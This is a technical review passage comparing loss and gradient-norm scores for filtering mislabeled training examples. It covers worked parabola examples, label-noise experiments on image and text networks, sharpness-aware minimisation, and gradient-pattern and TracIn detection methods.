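Early work disagreed about how well the loss approximates the gradient norm. In 2017, Katharopoulos and Fleuret presented a proof that the two rank examples in the same order. The proof uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the predicted probabilities. The norm of that gradient is $1/p_c$, which rises with the loss. The result does not extend to the full gradient, which also depends on the softmax function and the rest of the Jacobian. In their experiments, examples with a large gradient also had a high loss, but in the word-prediction network some examples with a high loss had a small gradient.

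A year later, Katharopoulos and Fleuret changed their view. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 and, every 3,000 updates, computed three scores for 1,024 images: the loss, the exact full gradient norm, and the bound based on $\|p-y\|$. They turned each score into probabilities for picking an image, then compared the probabilities from the loss and the bound with those from the full norm. Over 16,384 values, the squared differences added up to 0.017 for the loss and 0.002 for the bound. The bound followed the full norm almost perfectly, but they found that the loss did so only where gradients were very small.

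The near-perfect match for the bound supports the paper's assumption that sensitivity varied little between images in this network. The poor result for the loss is harder to apply to filtering, because a filter uses only the ranking, while squared differences compare the sizes of the scores. The loss has no upper limit and the norm does, so the loss would do badly on this measure even if it ranked every image correctly. Some of the disagreement is probably in the ranking too. With 100 classes, any two labels with probabilities below about 29% can appear in either order, and early in training that includes most labels.

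In a newer comparison, Baygorrea and Gomes found less difference between the loss and the loss-layer norm as detectors of wrong labels. In small networks trained on ten-class image data, the two AUROCs differed by at most 0.001 over the first ten passes. The reversals that cross-entropy permits evidently had little effect on detection there.

Li and colleagues compared the loss with a gradient norm that covers part of the last four blocks of each network, which is closer to the full norm. The networks had finished training, and most had fitted nearly all their wrong labels. Some of the AUROCs are below.

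| Network and labels | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | 0.880 | 0.882 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.757 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa, question pairs, 40% symmetric | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| DeBERTa, news articles, 38% human errors | 0.460 | 0.476 |

The AUROCs of loss and gradient norm differed by at most 0.02 in all eight image settings and in eight of the nine text settings. The exception was RoBERTa on question pairs. The gradient norm was the worse detector in 11 of the 17 settings, usually by very little, as one would expect if sensitivity adds a small amount of noise. But two scores with similar AUROCs can still rank examples differently. Both can reach 0.75 and miss different wrong labels.

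Output gradients and full gradients appear to diverge in large language models. *LESSER* (2026) uses only the gradients at a model's output layer to score how useful training problems are likely to be. In a reinforcement learning experiment on arithmetic puzzles, its ranking of 1,835 problems had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from full gradients, and the two methods had 69% of their selected problems in common. These scores measure usefulness rather than gradient length, so the results only roughly indicate how PRL(L) and PRL(G) would compare.

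The network's design also affects how much wrong labels stand out by gradient norm. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) trained networks with and without batch normalization on data that included wrong labels, then computed every example's full gradient norm. With batch normalization, the wrong labels had clearly larger gradients than the clean ones. Without it, their gradients were smaller and harder to tell apart from those of clean examples. Batch normalization may have changed the sensitivities or how closely the network fitted the wrong labels, and the norm alone cannot separate the two. Either way, the result is awkward for PRL(G), because that filter does not work with batch normalization, which made the wrong labels easier to detect.

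## What pictures of the loss landscape show

Liu and colleagues argue that the wrong labels missed by a gradient filter do less harm than those missed by a loss filter. They support this with theorems and a picture of the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss over all parameter settings. Each training example has its own landscape, and training minimises the average loss across examples. An example's loss is sharp, or has high curvature, if it rises quickly as the parameters move away from its minimum, and flat if it rises slowly.

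### A drawing of two mistakes

The figure by Liu and colleagues is a drawing, not a plot of measured losses. One panel shows a corrupted example that a gradient filter has missed. Its loss is flat, so adding it to the clean losses barely changes the shape of the total. The other panel shows a corrupted example that a loss filter has missed. The loss of this example may be extremely sharp, and adding it reshapes the total and can move the minimum.

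The idea behind it holds for a parabola. If an example's loss is $a\,d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from its minimum, its gradient has size $2ad$, which equals $2\sqrt{a\cdot\text{loss}}$. If two examples have the same loss but one has 100 times the curvature, that one has ten times the gradient, so a gradient filter drops it first even though a loss filter ranks the two equally.

A small gradient does not guarantee a flat loss, because even a sharp parabola has a small gradient near its minimum. A gradient filter will therefore keep a corrupted example whose loss is sharply curved if the model already fits that example closely. Whether this matters depends on where training converges.

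### Spurious minima

Shah and colleagues' min-k method draws $k$ examples and trains on the one with the smallest loss. Their figure shows a model with a single parameter $w$. The loss for each example is a parabola, with its minimum at the true value $w^*$ if the example is clean and at a wrong value $w_B$ if it is corrupted. The parabolas differ in curvature. Training starts at $w_B$, where the corrupted losses are all zero, so the method favours corrupted examples.

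An example's chance of selection depends only on its rank by loss, so it changes only where two loss curves cross. Between two neighboring crossings, the expected training step follows the gradient of a fixed weighted sum of parabolas, which is also a parabola. If that parabola's minimum lies between the same two crossings, training can stop there. Several such spurious minima can lie between $w_B$ and $w^*$.

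Shah and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding them. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest among all the examples, and let $\hat p$ be the highest probability, anywhere on the landscape, that a step uses a corrupted example. If

$$\hat p<\frac{1}{1+\kappa\sqrt\kappa},$$

training escapes every spurious minimum from any starting point and ends where the clean examples have the smallest losses. With two draws and 20% corruption, $\hat p$ is 0.36, so the condition requires $\kappa$ to be below 1.47. With three draws, the limit falls to 1.03. When the condition fails, the outcome may depend on the starting point. Shah and colleagues found that random starting points worked better in practice than this worst case suggests.

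### Two filters on the same parabolas

An invented example shows how the two filters compare on such a landscape. The clean examples, 80% of the data, all have the loss $w^2$, so the right answer is $w=0$. The corrupted examples, the other 20%, all have the loss $\kappa(1-w)^2$, which pulls $w$ towards 1. Each filter drops 20% of the data, reselected as $w$ changes, and the model trains on the rest.

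With $\kappa=100$, the fit to all the data is $w=0.962$. Each corrupted example has a loss of 0.15 there and each clean one 0.92, so the loss filter drops a quarter of the clean examples and keeps every corrupted one. Training then settles at $w=0.971$, where the corrupted and clean losses are 0.085 and 0.94, and the filter makes the same choice. At that point, each corrupted example has a gradient norm of 5.8 and each clean one 1.9, so a gradient filter drops the corrupted examples and training reaches $w=0$.

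The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a filter keeps corrupted examples amounting to a share $r$ of the dataset and clean ones amounting to a share $s$. Training on them comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

$$s\,w=r\,\kappa\,(1-w),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{r\kappa}{s}.$$

This is a lasting resting point only if the filter still prefers the corrupted examples there. A loss filter does so when $\kappa(1-w)^2<w^2$, which means that $w/(1-w)$ exceeds $\sqrt\kappa$. A gradient filter does so when $\kappa(1-w)<w$, which means that $w/(1-w)$ exceeds $\kappa$. Substituting the balance gives

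$$\text{loss filter: } r\sqrt\kappa>s,\qquad\qquad \text{gradient filter: } r>s.$$

The condition for the gradient filter does not depend on curvature. If the gradients of a minority of the kept examples cancel those of the majority, each gradient in the minority must be longer than each one in the majority, so the filter removes the minority.

In the example, $r$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.6, so the loss filter has a bad resting point whenever $\kappa$ exceeds 9. If it starts from the fit to all the data, it reaches that point only when $\kappa$ exceeds 16.

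| $\kappa$ | Fit to all data | Loss filter, from there | Gradient filter, from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0 |

The gradient filter can also have a bad resting point. If 40% of the examples are corrupted and the filter drops 40% of the data, it can keep all the corrupted examples and only a third of the clean ones. Then $r$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.2, so a bad resting point exists at any curvature. The filter avoids it when it starts from the fit to all the data, but could reach it from another starting point.

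The flat case, $\kappa=0.01$, corresponds to the other panel of the drawing. For $w$ between 0.0099 and 0.091, the corrupted examples have larger losses but smaller gradients than the clean ones. A loss filter therefore drops all the corrupted examples, while a gradient filter keeps them all and drops clean examples instead. Although the gradient filter fails completely at detection here, the loss on the set it keeps has its minimum at $w=0.003$, close to the correct value. Once $w$ falls below 0.0099, the gradient filter starts dropping the corrupted examples.

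The rule also shows how conservative the condition of Shah and colleagues is. Replacing $r$ and $s$ with the selection probabilities $\hat p$ and $1-\hat p$ gives a limit of $1/(1+\sqrt\kappa)$, which is 9.1% at $\kappa=100$, compared with 0.1% under their condition. Their limit is lower because they allow curvature to vary within each group. They calculate the resting point as if all the corrupted losses were sharp and all the clean ones flat, and then also allow for a sharp clean loss crossing a flat corrupted one.

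### What makes a corrupted loss sharp

In this example, the loss filter fails only because the corrupted losses are much sharper than the clean ones. A wrong label alone does not cause that difference. In linear regression, the curvature $\|x\|^2$ depends only on the input, so changing the target moves the parabola without changing its shape. The case $\kappa=100$ therefore corresponds to a regression with clean inputs of length 1 and corrupted inputs of length 10, much like the leverage point in the previous section.

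The same holds for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits is $p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the labeled class. Swapping the label replaces $p_c$ with $1-p_c$ and leaves the product unchanged. A deep network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, which adds a term to the curvature that does depend on the label.

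If labels are corrupted at random, the corrupted examples in a linear model start out no sharper on average than the clean ones. With equal curvatures, $\kappa$ is 1 and both filters have the same condition, $r>s$. The sharp survivor in the drawing becomes likely if an adversary picks influential inputs to relabel, or if a network becomes sharp around wrong labels by fitting them.

With cross-entropy, the gradient can also be large where the loss has little curvature. When the model gives the label a probability of 1%, the slope is 0.99 but the curvature is only 0.01. When the model is undecided, the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. A gradient filter would drop the first example because its loss is steep there, even though it is close to a straight line. A drawing made of parabolas doesn't show this case.

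### Gradients that cancel

With one parameter, clean gradients all point the same way, so each contributes its full length to the average gradient. With more parameters, they can point in different directions, and the differences cancel in the average but still add to each example's gradient norm.

Adding a second parameter $v$ can make the rule fail. Suppose each clean example has the loss $w^2+(v-z)^2$, where $z$ is 5 for half of them and −5 for the other half. Each corrupted example has the loss $4(1-w)^2$, and 20% of the examples are again corrupted. For any $v$, at least half of the clean examples have a gradient norm of 10 or more, while the corrupted examples have gradient norms of at most 8 when $w$ is between 0 and 1. A gradient filter that drops 20% of the data therefore drops only clean examples, and $w$ settles at 0.571, compared with 0.5 without a filter.

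The kept shares are still $r=0.2$ and $s=0.6$, so under the one-parameter rule there would be no bad resting point. A loss filter fails in the same way here, and the factor of $\sqrt d$ in PRL(G)'s guarantee has the same cause.

The example also shows how corrupted examples that survive the filter can do damage together, even if each looks harmless. At $w=0.571$, each corrupted gradient has a length of only 3.4, about a third of the length of those the filter discards, but they all point the same way, so their effects add up. The drawing shows only one flat survivor, which would hardly matter among a thousand examples.

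Shah and colleagues extend their condition to several dimensions by adding a term for the angle at which a corrupted example pulls. A large angle weakens the pull away from $w^*$, but it may also raise the example's loss, which would make it more likely to be left out. They do not resolve this trade-off.

### Sharp examples with correct labels

The drawing shows corrupted examples that a filter misses but omits clean examples that it discards. PRL(G) can discard sharp clean examples, as it did with the correctly labeled leverage point in the previous section, and these may be the ones that constrain the model's parameters.

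Suppose 70% of the data are clean examples with loss $w^2$, 10% are clean examples with the sharper loss $100w^2$, and 20% are corrupted examples with loss $4(1-w)^2$. The sharp clean examples keep the fit to all the data at $w=0.07$, close to the clean optimum of $w=0$. The gradient norm there is 13.9 for the sharp clean examples, 7.4 for the corrupted examples, and 0.14 for the other clean ones. A filter that drops the 20% of examples with the largest gradient norms removes all the sharp clean examples and only half of the corrupted ones. Training then settles at $w=0.36$, much farther from the clean optimum than with no filter.

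A loss filter succeeds from the same starting point. The corrupted examples have a loss of 3.5, the sharp clean ones 0.48 and the others almost zero, so the filter drops exactly the corrupted examples and training reaches 0. Both filters can get stuck at 0.36 from a bad enough start, but only the gradient filter gets stuck there when it starts from the fit to all the data. The advantage in the drawing therefore depends on sharp examples being mostly corrupted.

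The drawing supports only one of the two gradient filters that Liu and colleagues propose, PRL(G). The other, PRL(L), does not account for sensitivity, so in the parabola example with $\kappa=100$ it settles at 0.971, as the loss filter does. However, Liu and colleagues found PRL(L) more accurate than PRL(G) when they compared the two directly on a residual network.

### Measured curvature under label corruption

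In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured a related kind of sharpness for individual examples. They changed each image slightly in random directions, recorded how much this changed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and averaged the result over all training epochs. To test this measure, they randomly corrupted 1% to 10% of the labels and trained networks until they fitted the wrong labels.

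The loss had high curvature around examples with wrong labels. On handwritten digits, the AUROC for finding these examples by curvature was at least 0.999 at every corruption rate. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.974 at 1% corruption to 0.929 at 10%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.909 to 0.843. At 10%, a detection method based on predicted probabilities did slightly better on both CIFAR datasets.

Many other high-curvature images were unusual or ambiguous rather than mislabeled, such as uncommon handbags in a set of clothing photographs. In CIFAR-100, 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. A filter that removed high-curvature images would lose some rare, correctly labeled ones, as in the example with sharp clean losses.

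These measurements do not test the drawing directly, because they describe how the loss responds to changes in the input, while the drawing shows how it responds to changes in the parameters. The two kinds of curvature can be unrelated. In linear regression, curvature with respect to the parameters is $\|x\|^2$, which varies from example to example, but curvature with respect to the input is $\|w\|^2$, which is the same for all of them. Input curvature is also not always reliable for single examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, average curvature tracked how much a model had memorised, but a single image's curvature was a poor predictor of how often the model copied it.

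Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. They split the weights into directions and ordered these by the approximate curvature of the average loss with respect to the parameters. In the last layer, the tenth of the directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to images with memorised labels.

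This is compatible with the finding that memorised labels are sharp. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised label is sharp in a different direction, so its curvature is very small when averaged over all examples, while features that many images share have moderate curvature in the same directions. Suppose that one of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects no other example. The average curvature along that direction is 0.1. If every example has a curvature of 1 along another direction, the average there is 1, ten times as high.

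If this explanation is right, an example with a sharp loss that survives filtering may add curvature to the average loss only along a direction that matters little to other examples. However, the experiment used random errors. Systematic errors are more likely to share directions, and their curvatures can then add up.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions of the landscape, gives another reason to link flatness with robustness. Each step moves the parameters a small distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This approximates minimising the largest loss within a distance ρ. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced the method and suggested that it should resist wrong labels, because these labels perturb the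 training landscape and SAM favours parameters that tolerate perturbation.

SAM resists corrupted labels. *SAMPa* (2024) compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with some of the labels redrawn at random. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Labels redrawn | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 20% | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| 40% | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| 60% | 76.3 | 83.8 |
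| 80% | 44.4 | 48.0 |

The benefit of SAM is negligible on clean data and reaches 7.5 points when 60% of labels are corrupted. Flatness at the end of training probably doesn't explain this benefit. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out that under label corruption, test accuracy peaks in the middle of training, long before the loss converges. They look for the cause of the benefit in the path that training takes.

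They used a version of SAM that makes the uphill move separately for each example. They could then apply the move to only one of the gradient's two factors, the Jacobian or the output error. On CIFAR-10 with 30% random corruption, the best test accuracies were:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% |
| SAM on the output error only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
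| Full SAM | 69.5% |

A linear two-class model offers a plausible mechanism for the change to the output error. In this model, the uphill move lowers the labeled class's logit by the same amount for all inputs of equal length. If that amount is 1, the gradient is multiplied by 2.6 for an example whose label has a probability of 98%, but by only 1.08 for one whose label has a probability of 12%. Clean examples, which the model usually fits first, therefore keep more of their influence. Baek and colleagues saw this effect in deep networks too, but the table shows that it contributed little.

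Nearly all of SAM's benefit came through the Jacobian. In a two-layer linear network, this part of SAM acts approximately as a penalty on the size of the internal activations and the last layer's weights. The penalty keeps the outputs small, so clean examples retain some loss and continue to guide training after the model classifies them correctly. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary training raised accuracy to 60.8%, achieving about half of SAM's gain.

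SAM's success is therefore weak evidence that the drawing is accurate. It suggests that sensitivity matters, since activations and last-layer weights help determine how strongly an example affects the parameters. But SAM reduces sensitivity across the network rather than discarding particular examples, as PRL(G) does.

Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, looked at individual entries of the gradient instead of its length. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric corruption, SAM shrank 35% to 45% of the entries compared with ordinary training. On those entries, the ordinary gradient increasingly resembled the gradient from the wrong labels alone, and their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.7 (1 would mean the same direction). Part of this resemblance is expected, because wrong labels dominate the whole gradient once the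 network has fitted the clean ones.

Luong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they restored the shrunken entries to their ordinary values and left the rest of SAM unchanged. By the end of training, the network had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under full SAM, while its accuracy on the clean training examples was similar. SAM can thus weaken the parts of an update that fit wrong labels without discarding any examples, which a filter that keeps or drops whole gradients can't do.

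Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment because it is based on a linear model. The Jacobian is fixed in such a model, so SAM can change only the output error, which contributed little in Baek and colleagues' deep network.

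## How both scores change as a network fits wrong labels

In ordinary training, a large network eventually predicts nearly all of the wrong labels it is trained on, though sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) slows this process. Examples with wrong labels have large losses and gradients early in training and small ones at the end, so a filter's success depends heavily on when it computes its scores. Late scores miss wrong labels that the network has memorised, while early scores also flag correctly labelled examples that it has not yet learned.

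### One wrong label from start to finish

The table shows invented probabilities for two photographs of cats as a three-class network trains. One photograph is wrongly labeled "dog" and the other is correctly labeled "cat". In every row after the first, most of the mislabeled photograph's probability not assigned to "dog" goes to "cat".

| Stage | Probability of "dog" (wrong label) | Loss | Loss-layer norm | Probability of "cat" (right label) | Loss | Loss-layer norm |
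|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Network recognises cats | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Network starts to fit the wrong label | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network has memorised it | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Between the second row and the last, the wrong label's loss-layer norm falls by a factor of 100. The full gradient norm is the output error multiplied by the example's sensitivity, so it also shrinks unless the sensitivity grows about a hundredfold.

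In the first row, neither score indicates which labels are wrong. But Paul and colleagues initially reported that GraNd, their averaged full gradient norm, picked out useful examples even before training. Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce this in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* and traced the original result to a bug in the software library Flax. In their corrected version, Paul and colleagues report that scores from an untrained network perform poorly.

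Fitting also brings the rankings by loss and by loss-layer norm closer together. With cross-entropy, the two rankings can order a pair of examples differently only if their values of $1-p_c$ are within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of each other. Many doubtful labels are that close early in training, but in a fitted network the values may range from 0.01 down to 0.00001, and far fewer pairs are that close.

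### How wrong labels come to dominate the gradient

The second row of the table is the best time to filter and also the time when wrong labels start to do the most harm. Suppose there are two classes, a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the network gives the true class a probability $s$ on every example. The output error is then proportional to $1-s$ for a right label and to $s$ for a wrong one. The wrong labels have the larger total once

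$$\varepsilon s>(1-\varepsilon)(1-s),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>1-\varepsilon .$$

When 20% of the labels are wrong and $s=0.95$, the wrong labels contribute 0.19 to the output error and the right ones 0.04, so a fifth of the examples accounts for 83% of the total.

Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this shift occurs even in a linear classifier. Their inputs form two Gaussian clusters around the points $v$ and $-v$, and each label has a probability Δ of being redrawn at random, so about half of the redrawn labels are wrong. The number of dimensions must be slightly smaller than the number of examples, and the clusters must be narrow enough. With high probability, gradient descent then passes through two phases:

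1. At first, the majority of right labels steers the classifier towards the correct separator, and accuracy on the mislabeled examples rises. Meanwhile the output errors of right labels shrink and those of wrong labels grow.
2. Once the classifier has learned the shared direction $v$, the gradient turns towards directions at right angles to it. There are enough of these for the classifier to fit every wrong label eventually.

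The inputs are fixed in this model, so the output error alone causes the shift. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues saw the same two phases in a deep residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabeled images and later predicted their wrong labels.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the shift in gradients directly in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, using CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of which are wrong. They computed the gradient for each image under every possible label and compared it with the gradients of whole batches. Early in training, the batch gradients agreed best with the gradient for the true class, even for mislabeled images. Later in training, the batch gradients agreed best with the gradient for the wrong label those images had been given.

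A filter applied before the network fits the wrong labels can remove most of their effect on the gradient, because the examples that dominate the gradient also have the highest scores. But Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues object that a small-loss filter keeps easy examples, whose small gradients slow down learning. The objection applies at least as much to a gradient filter, which selects for small gradients directly. The method Liu and colleagues propose keeps every example and adds a term to the loss that draws predictions towards the network's earlier outputs. This term cancels much of the wrong labels' effect on the gradient and keeps correctly labelled examples contributing to it after the network has fitted them.

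### Scores after the network has fitted its wrong labels

Li and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of the two scores on fitted networks. They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the vision transformer ViT-S and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, with ordinary cross-entropy on 11 sets of wrong labels. These covered human errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, web labels for food photographs, and symmetric corruption at rates of 20% to 60%. Training usually lasted 40 passes through the data. They saved the network after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 passes, scored 5,000 random training examples, and repeated every setting five times.

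Their gradient norm covers about three million parameters in ViT-S. It leaves out the classification layer and every block before the last four, so it only approximates the full gradient norm that PRL(G) uses.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong labels with ViT-S.

| Labels | Loss, 2 passes | Loss, 40 passes | Gradient norm, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.882 |
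| CIFAR-10, 17% human errors | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human errors | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

When examples are scored matters far more than whether they are scored by loss or gradient norm. On the labels with 40% human errors, scoring after the fortieth pass instead of the second lowers the AUROC of the loss by 0.22, while switching from loss to gradient norm at that point changes the AUROC by 0.01. By the fortieth pass, the network predicts the wrong label it was given for 99% of the mislabeled examples.

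Over all 22 combinations of network and labels, the mean AUROC was 0.838 for the loss and 0.830 for the gradient norm, and the two never differed by more than 0.025. The loss had the higher AUROC in all ten settings with symmetric corruption, where sensitivity probably only adds noise to the ranking. With human and web labels, neither score was consistently better.

Li and colleagues also ran ViT-S on structured errors, in which 40% of the labels in a class move to a similar class. On CIFAR-10, the gradient norm did slightly better than the loss (0.823 against 0.809), and all five of its runs beat every run of the loss. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse (0.584 against 0.590), and both scores were close to chance.

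On text, both scores had lost nearly all their ability to identify wrong labels. Across nine settings with the language models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, the mean AUROC was 0.564 for the loss and 0.557 for the gradient norm. The only large gap between the two was for RoBERTa on question pairs, where three of the five runs had not fitted the wrong labels.

Two scores can have the same AUROC but rank examples differently. Suppose A and B have wrong labels and C and D have right ones. One score ranks them A, C, B, D from worst to best, and the other ranks them B, D, A, C. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but a filter that drops the two worst-ranked examples would drop A and C under the first score and B and D under the second.

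Late scores can still help clean a dataset. In the 11 ViT-S settings, Li and colleagues removed the examples with the highest final loss and trained again from the same starting point. About 75% of the removed labels were wrong, and mean test accuracy rose from 77.3% to 85.8%. They did not repeat this with the gradient norm.

These networks had trained on every wrong label from the beginning, which is the worst case for late scoring. A filter that runs throughout training keeps most wrong labels out of the updates, so the network has less chance to memorise them. The scores of the wrong labels that the filter lets through can still change as shown in the first table.

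### Why the pattern of a gradient outlasts its length

When a network memorises a label, the gradient for that example shrinks but keeps much of its pattern across the weights. For one position in a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the incoming activations, which reflect the photograph, and the backpropagated error signal, which depends on the label. Fitting the label shrinks the error signal towards zero but does not necessarily change how the remaining error is distributed over the weights.

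An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this helps. Cat photographs produce activations of $(3,1)$ and dog photographs $(1,3)$. The errors, ignoring signs, are in the proportions $(2,1)$ for the label "cat" and $(1,2)$ for the label "dog". Multiplying each error by each activation gives the following patterns over the four weights.

| Photograph and label | Pattern | Similarity to correct cats | Similarity to correct dogs |
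|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labeled "cat" | (6, 2, 3, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Dog labeled "dog" | (1, 3, 2, 6) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Cat labeled "dog" | (3, 1, 6, 2) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The similarity between two patterns is the cosine of the angle between them. The mislabeled cat's pattern matches neither class well, but if its label is changed back to "cat", its pattern matches those of the other cats exactly. Memorising the wrong label might make all four numbers in the pattern a thousand times smaller. Any filter based on length would then miss the example, but every similarity would stay the same.

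Li and colleagues turned this into a test. They take the absolute values of each example's gradient, divide them by their sum, and average the results for each labeled class. They then compare each example with the average for its own label and the average for the closest other class, and flag it if the other class fits better. On the labels with 40% human errors, the score behind this test had an AUROC of 0.965 after 40 passes, compared with 0.748 for the length of the same gradients. The score's mean AUROC was 0.949 over the 22 image settings and 0.723 over the nine text settings.

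Removing the division by the sum lowered the AUROC on the same labels to 0.784. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the example's own gradient, so the division can affect the score only through the class averages, which a few examples with long gradients would otherwise dominate.

The signal comes mostly from the layers before the classification layer. When Li and colleagues applied the test to the classification layer alone, its mean AUROC in the ViT-S settings fell from 0.957 after two passes to 0.654 at the end of training. PRL(L) uses the network's outputs, so it captures little of this signal once the network has fitted the labels. PRL(G) computes the gradients that contain the signal but uses only their norm.

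### Adding up the gradient over training

Another way to recover the signal is to combine scores from several points in training. A step with learning rate η on example $i$ alone moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$ and lowers the example's own loss by about $\eta\|g_i\|^2$. This quantity is a simple form of self-influence, the effect of a training example on its own loss. A method called TracIn adds it up over saved copies of the network:

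$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\|g_i(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

With a single saved copy of the network, TracIn ranks examples exactly as the gradient norm does. If it uses several copies saved during training, it can still detect a wrong label that the network has since memorised, because its sum includes terms from the early copies.

*f-INE* (2025) explains the link to wrong labels this way. A mislabeled example helps lower the loss on its own incorrect label, while correct examples get more help from others like them. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, the paper's influence estimate found about as many of them as TracIn and somewhat more than influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of removing an example from the training set.

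In Li and colleagues' experiments, the final gradient norm had a mean AUROC of 0.830 on images and 0.557 on text. TracIn with five saved copies of the network raised these to 0.935 and 0.760. But the loss after two passes through the training data did better than TracIn in seven of the eight image settings where the two were compared. The difference was largest with 60% symmetric corruption, where the loss scored 0.992 and TracIn scored 0.842. If a copy of the network from early in training is available, its loss takes less computation than a sum of gradients over the whole run and is usually more accurate.

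### Correct examples that look wrong

Scoring early in training can flag correctly labeled examples as mislabeled. After two passes through CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Li and colleagues' ViT-S network still misclassified 8.8% of the training images, and their gradient-pattern test flagged 9.0% of the training images as mislabeled. After 40 passes, the test flagged only 1%. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes high self-influence as a sign that an example is surprising or difficult for the model to fit. Many mislabeled examples fit that description, but so do rare or ambiguous examples with correct labels.

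Data-pruning researchers treat these difficult examples as the most valuable. With clean labels, Paul and colleagues discarded the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores, the averaged loss-layer norms, without losing accuracy.

To find out where high scores stop being useful, "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" ranked the training images by EL2N after ten passes and trained new networks on a window containing 40% of the data. Test accuracy rose as the window moved towards higher scores, until the window reached the very top. Even with clean labels, the best window left out about 500 of the 50,000 images. It left out more after the labels of a random 10% of the images were shuffled. Images with corrupted labels tended to have higher EL2N scores than the others, and most scored higher after corruption than before.

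The images with the highest scores on clean data were often blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. Leaving them out improved accuracy when the window held 40% of the data, but not when it held 50%. The right cutoff thus depends on the corruption rate and the size of the dataset, and Paul and colleagues suggest using a validation set to choose both ends of the window.

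Averaging over ten training runs also made their scores less noisy than a filter's. Scores from a single run were clearly worse for pruning, and both PRL filters compute scores from one network at one step.

Human errors make the problem harder because they are most common on difficult images. Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 CIFAR images, each labeled by about 51 people, using one randomly chosen person's label for each image. About 5% of these labels were wrong. Images on which fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class accounted for 62% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. A filter that dropped all of these images would therefore remove most of the errors, but also about three right labels for every wrong one.

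Pan and colleagues separate mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones with high loss by checking which class's probability rises fastest. In their experiment with 40% human errors, some correctly labeled dogs had average losses above 1.2 over the first 30 passes, as high as those of cats mislabeled "dog". But the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class on the real dogs, while "cat" rose slightly faster on the mislabeled cats. Suppose a network gives a real dog probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.32 for "dog" over three passes, and 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 for "cat". After the third pass, the loss is still above 1.1 and the network still predicts "cat", but the gap between the two classes has narrowed from 0.20 to 0.10.

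The method tracks this gap between the label and every other class, and uses a standard statistical test to detect an upward trend. It keeps an example if all the gaps move in the label's favour. When combined with existing filters, it recovered correctly labelled examples that those filters had rejected. The method relies on the early phase in which right labels dominate the gradient, so it would fail where most examples of a class have the same wrong label.

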